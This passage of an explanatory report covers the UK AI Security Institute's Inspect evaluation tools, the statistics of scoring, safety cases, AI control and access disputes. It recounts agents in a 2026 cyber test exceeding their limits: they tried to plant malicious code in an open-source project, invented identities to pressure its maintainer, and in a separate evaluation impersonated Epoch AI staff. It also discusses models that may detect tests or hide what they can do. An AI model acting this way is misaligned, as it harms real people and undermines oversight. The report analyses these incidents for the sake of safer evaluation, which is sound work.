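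Comparing the models question by question gives a more precise answer, because both got many of the same questions right or wrong. Suppose they differ on only 14 questions, with the second model right on nine and the first on five. The standard error of the gap falls to 3.7 points, which is still too large to rank them. With the same pattern of answers, the testers would need about 330 questions for a four-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

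Asking each question several times makes the score more precise, but only up to a point. The institute usually collects five answers per question and averages the grades. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, collecting a second answer to each question reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the score still depends on which questions were chosen.

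If several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may get them all wrong, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. Inspect can make the adjustment if the tester specifies which questions belong together.

These errors are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical testing software reported standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Scores on the institute's smaller tests can also vary a lot by chance. By the same formula, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the 14 apprentice-level hacking challenges has a standard error of about 13 points, so its gain of one challenge over the previous version is weak evidence of progress.

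### What the institute added, and who uses it

In November 2024 the institute and its partners Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute released Inspect Evals, a shared library of ready-made tests. It began with dozens of public benchmarks, including hacking and software engineering tasks that had been slow to set up. Testers could now run these tasks with one command. The library held more than 70 evaluations by July 2025, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), and more than 200 by June 2026.

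Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library. At first the institute invited contributions from anyone, but Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* states that only approved contributors may now submit code. Others can report a fault and upload the logs that show it. The institute keeps many of its own tests private, so outsiders can examine the software behind its published scores but can't repeat all the tests.

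Another addition, UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, introduced a standard format for testing agents on hacking tasks, because teams that wrote their own set-up code found it hard to reproduce one another's results. It also encourages testers to check that each task is solvable, since an impossible task would make every model look weaker than it is.

In August 2025 the institute published the tools it uses to isolate agents, with guidance on how strictly to limit a model's tools and its access to the host computer and the network. The institute was then mainly concerned about agents damaging systems by accident, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

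More serious problems followed in 2026. In April, staff reported that an agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators. Later that year, the institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it described security changes to its testing and acknowledged that more were needed.

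The institute has also released tools for reading long agent records, and one called optstop that repeats a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. The *Engineering Playbook* of June 2026 describes the wider computing systems an organisation needs to run such tests at large scale.

Organisations outside the institute also use Inspect. Ilott and Leung reported in November 2024 that other governments and some leading AI developers were using it. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and one of its staff called the software "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, switched to Inspect from its own software after a three-month trial. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted the isolation tools. Anthropic's Petri, which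 tests how models behave in invented scenarios, is on UK AISI's list of Inspect extensions. Academic projects such as *BenchMarker* (2026), which looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests, also use Inspect.

Much of this evidence comes from the institute's own announcements, but METR's and Apollo's decisions to build on Inspect are a stronger sign of its value than the number of contributors. Public software can also outlast changes at the institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, makes this point but calls the protection partial, because tools don't give anyone the authority to act on the results.

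### Why two teams can still get different results

Two teams using Inspect can run the same questions with the same scorer and publish different scores, because testers choose their own prompts, tools and computing budget. The institute found in its own elicitation work that better instructions and tools alone can raise a model's score. A standard error measures chance in the sampling, not how well the testers drew out the model's abilities.

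Computing time can matter even more. Testers usually limit it by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used Inspect to give six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models could submit answers repeatedly. In one version they received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other they received only confirmation that the software had saved it. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark, but the value of feedback and larger budgets varied. Feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can often see whether an attack has worked, but much less so for someone answering an exam question.

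Larger token budgets greatly improved the institute's cyber results. No model completed The Last Ones, its simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the most advanced models could complete from about two hours of human work to 14. The institute had used the smaller budget for its earlier estimate of how fast this length was doubling. With the larger budget, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. On a set of medical conversations, though, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

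Testing every model with the same settings would make scores easier to compare, but not necessarily fairer. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that some models benefit greatly from worked examples in the prompt, while others are more sensitive to the setting that controls how varied their answers are. When Inspect came out, the chief executive of the AI platform Hugging Face proposed a public ranking, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.'s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. Anyone running such a ranking would have to choose between giving every model the same set-up and looking for the best set-up for each.

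McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish their settings and show how scores change across a range of budgets. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If it has levelled off, the model may have reached its limit, or the testers may not have found the right way to use it.

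## What the leaders said testing cannot show

Even a precise test score doesn't settle whether a model is safe. The institute's leaders acknowledged this in their first year, and later events have confirmed most of their warnings. They took longer to recognize that a test could itself cause harm.

### A test is not a certificate

On the institute's first anniversary, in November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a particular model as safe. They held the companies ultimately responsible for the safety of their models. A month earlier, the institute's *Early lessons* had said that the science was too new for any outside tester to say confidently that a system was safe.

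To certify a model, a tester has to know that the tests cover the danger and what result counts as a failure. The institute knew neither. Its staff had found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area was little guide to how much the model could help an attacker in another. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union had agreed that frontier models should not have certain abilities, including some related to chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight, without suitable protections. But that November, Ilott and Leung were still working with other governments, companies and academics on specific thresholds.

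Britain still has no such thresholds. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The first is the lack of defined risk thresholds and acceptable harms.

Companies have the same difficulty with their own tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. A government certificate based on similar tests would have the same weakness and probably persuade more people.

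The tests are still useful. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whereas one that fails may only have needed better tools. A test result is therefore more reliable when it reveals a problem than when it reveals none, and developers need to know about problems to fix them before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

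### What testers can fail to find

In *Early lessons*, the institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get nearly as much out of a model as a determined user could. Testers have a few weeks, while users have as long as they like and can add tools or training that nobody foresaw.

The institute's later work on token budgets supports this warning. The same models could complete much longer cyber tasks when staff let them use more computing time.

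A model might also hide what it can do. In October 2024 the institute mentioned a concern that AI systems might in future be manipulated to fail particular tests. By March 2026, Irving was warning that models could recognise when they were being tested. Such a model might behave well, or perform badly, only during the test.

The evidence for deliberate hiding is much weaker than the evidence for poor elicitation. The institute's imperfect search of its test records in 2025 found no sign of hiding. In the summer of 2026, staff investigated test agents that had acted against real people and could not establish how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls the evidence on this mixed. The findings don't show that the agents were hiding anything, only that it is hard to tell from the records what a model believes about its situation.

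Irving also warned in March that people could still break models' safeguards, as the institute's staff had repeatedly done. Even if the staff fail to break a model's safeguards, that will show only that those people could not do it in the time they had.

### Risks that depend on how people use a model

Hogarth has said that many of AI's risks come from how people use a model. The same answer about laboratory methods might help a student or a poisoner, and a test can't show which of them will ask. *Early lessons* acknowledged that testers can't easily judge an AI system's risk by examining the system alone, because factors outside it affect how dangerous it is.

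The institute used a survey to learn how many people use AI for emotional support, which it could not have learned by putting questions to a model. Ilott and Leung said in 2024 that the institute was also funding research into systemic risks. This was a sensible response, but a company can't use such research to find out whether the model it plans to release next month will cause harm.

In his letter of February 2025, Kyle put more weight on the other possibility, that some risks would come from the models themselves. The two views are compatible, and the incident in the summer of 2026 supports both. Nobody told the agents to attack real people, but staff had set up the test in a way that made such attacks possible. The institute concluded that harm could come from capable agents exceeding their instructions in a laboratory, as well as from criminals misusing a public product.

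Testing shortly before release comes too late for that kind of harm. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warned that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their systems.

### The argument for safety cases

Irving's answer to the limits of testing was the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Other safety-critical industries already use this method. AISI published the reasoning in 2024 in *Safety cases at AISI*, which takes this definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. The developer writes the case because each company builds and protects its models differently.

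The argument runs as follows:

1. Some disasters, such as an irreversible loss of human control, require abilities that a model may not have.
2. While tests show that a model lacks those abilities, they are enough to rule out that disaster, however weak the safeguards.
3. Once a model has the abilities, the tests no longer reassure anyone, and the developer needs a different argument that the protections work.

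The third step is much harder than the second. Suppose a company relies on "control", meaning measures that contain a model even if it is trying to cause harm. The company might hire a red team to defeat those measures and offer the team's failure as evidence. But a lazy or unskilled team would fail too, so the company has to show that the team was capable and had good reason to try. It also has to specify where the model will run, which controls are in place and what the team was allowed to do, including whether it could keep refining its attacks. If the company later uses the model in another setting, the case may no longer apply.

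The institute didn't claim that anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. It proposed "sketches", detailed outlines with guesses in place of the missing evidence, so that other researchers could look for flaws. It had begun work on these with two leading AI companies and several research groups, including Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

The institute also acknowledged that researchers disagreed widely about whether capable models would try to defeat their own safety measures, and whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, even with AI assistance. Some thought that only mathematical proof would be enough, though most leading developers were not using such methods and nobody knew whether they would work for the largest models. One argument against preparing at all was that AI progress might level off before severe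 risks arose. The institute replied that, given the uncertainty, it made sense to prepare for both outcomes.

In cyber security, at least, progress did not level off. At the start of December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the hardest simulated network it had built. The models got in without human help. Kovacs (2026) covered the result in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, as did Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. According to Zorz, the network, called Zero Energy, imitated a company with strengthened defences, and its designers had not planted a route in.

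Zero Energy is a simulation, so it doesn't fully show whether a model would succeed against a well-defended real network. But a developer can now hardly argue that its best model is safe because it can't carry out a serious cyber-attack, which puts these models at the third step of the argument.

On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also believed, while "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

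One reason was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors thought AI had come much closer in recent months to improving itself without human involvement. If they are right, developers will have less time to gather the evidence a safety case needs.

The 2024 argument was right about what kind of evidence people would need, but nobody has yet produced enough of it. The argument's second step is also weak, because it relies on tests to show that a model lacks an ability, and those tests can miss abilities. A developer could therefore keep relying on a model's supposed inability for some time after the model had become dangerous.

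### Testing by permission

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the AI Safety Institute's reliance on voluntary access to models. A company that can refuse access can also decide which version to share, how much of it testers can examine and how long they have. The AI Safety Institute replied that it was a secondary check and not a regulator.

The institute's role as a secondary check is a fair answer to anyone who expected it to ban dangerous models, but it still needs access to models to check them. Ilott and Leung seemed to accept this in November 2024, when they welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. They called the plan a critical step towards giving the institute "the power and independence required" to improve AI safety over the long term, and said it would make clear to developers how they should work with the institute.

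Two years later there was still no such law, and in September 2026 the voluntary system faltered. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with the Prime Minister in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Further reports later that month said that both OpenAI and Anthropic would hold back new models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month for Anthropic.

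Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked the companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Its standard tier of testing takes only one to two weeks, so a 17-day delay could use up all the time available before a launch.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but concluded that voluntary cooperation was not enough. It does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that a company will act if the institute judges its model to be more dangerous than the company does. The ten gaps the committee identified include the lack of legal powers over access and of any power to restrict or halt a model's release.

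A British law might not have prevented the September dispute. The committee noted that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could perhaps make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if that law conflicted with a request from the White House, a company might delay its British launch. A law would do more to settle what the institute may ask for, and what happens when a company refuses, than to guarantee early access every time.

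Ministers have not committed themselves. In September, the day before Politico's report, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The institute has not asked for a regulator's powers. It said in October that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers and wanted to help the industry agree on good practice.

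### When a test does harm

In the summer of 2026, the institute's own testing exposed the public to danger, although its founding documents had described testing as a way to discover danger before it reached the public.

On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine cyber test. Some of the AI agents had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it, who refused. The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

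The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. Staff found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 rate, about one run in five, is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left online. The usual calculation of a standard error assumes that runs are independent of one another, which these were not.

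AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear impossible within its intended limits, but agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions. Staff had not told the agents to stay away from real people, thinking it unnecessary for models trained to behave well. They also did not monitor the runs live with purpose-built tools. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and conceded that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved.

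The agents did not break out of their sandbox. Staff had deliberately given them internet access so that the test would reflect what a human attacker could do, and had switched off the filters to see the models' full ability. Both choices are reasonable for a tester who worries about missing something, but they also gave the agents more freedom to do damage, and that danger grows as models become more capable.

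The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. Staff had tightened control over what agents could reach on the internet, started monitoring tests live and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, supported the work, which the institute described as a first phase. The institute had also said in August that it intended to have METR independently review the incident.

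Tighter controls make tests less realistic. An agent with restricted internet access is less like a real attacker, so its score may understate what the model could do outside the test. The institute aims to keep tests as realistic as it safely can, but it may have to accept somewhat less informative results for the sake of safety.

Other testers face the same problem. In October 2026, agents in an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events and reports that the agents reached no private data.
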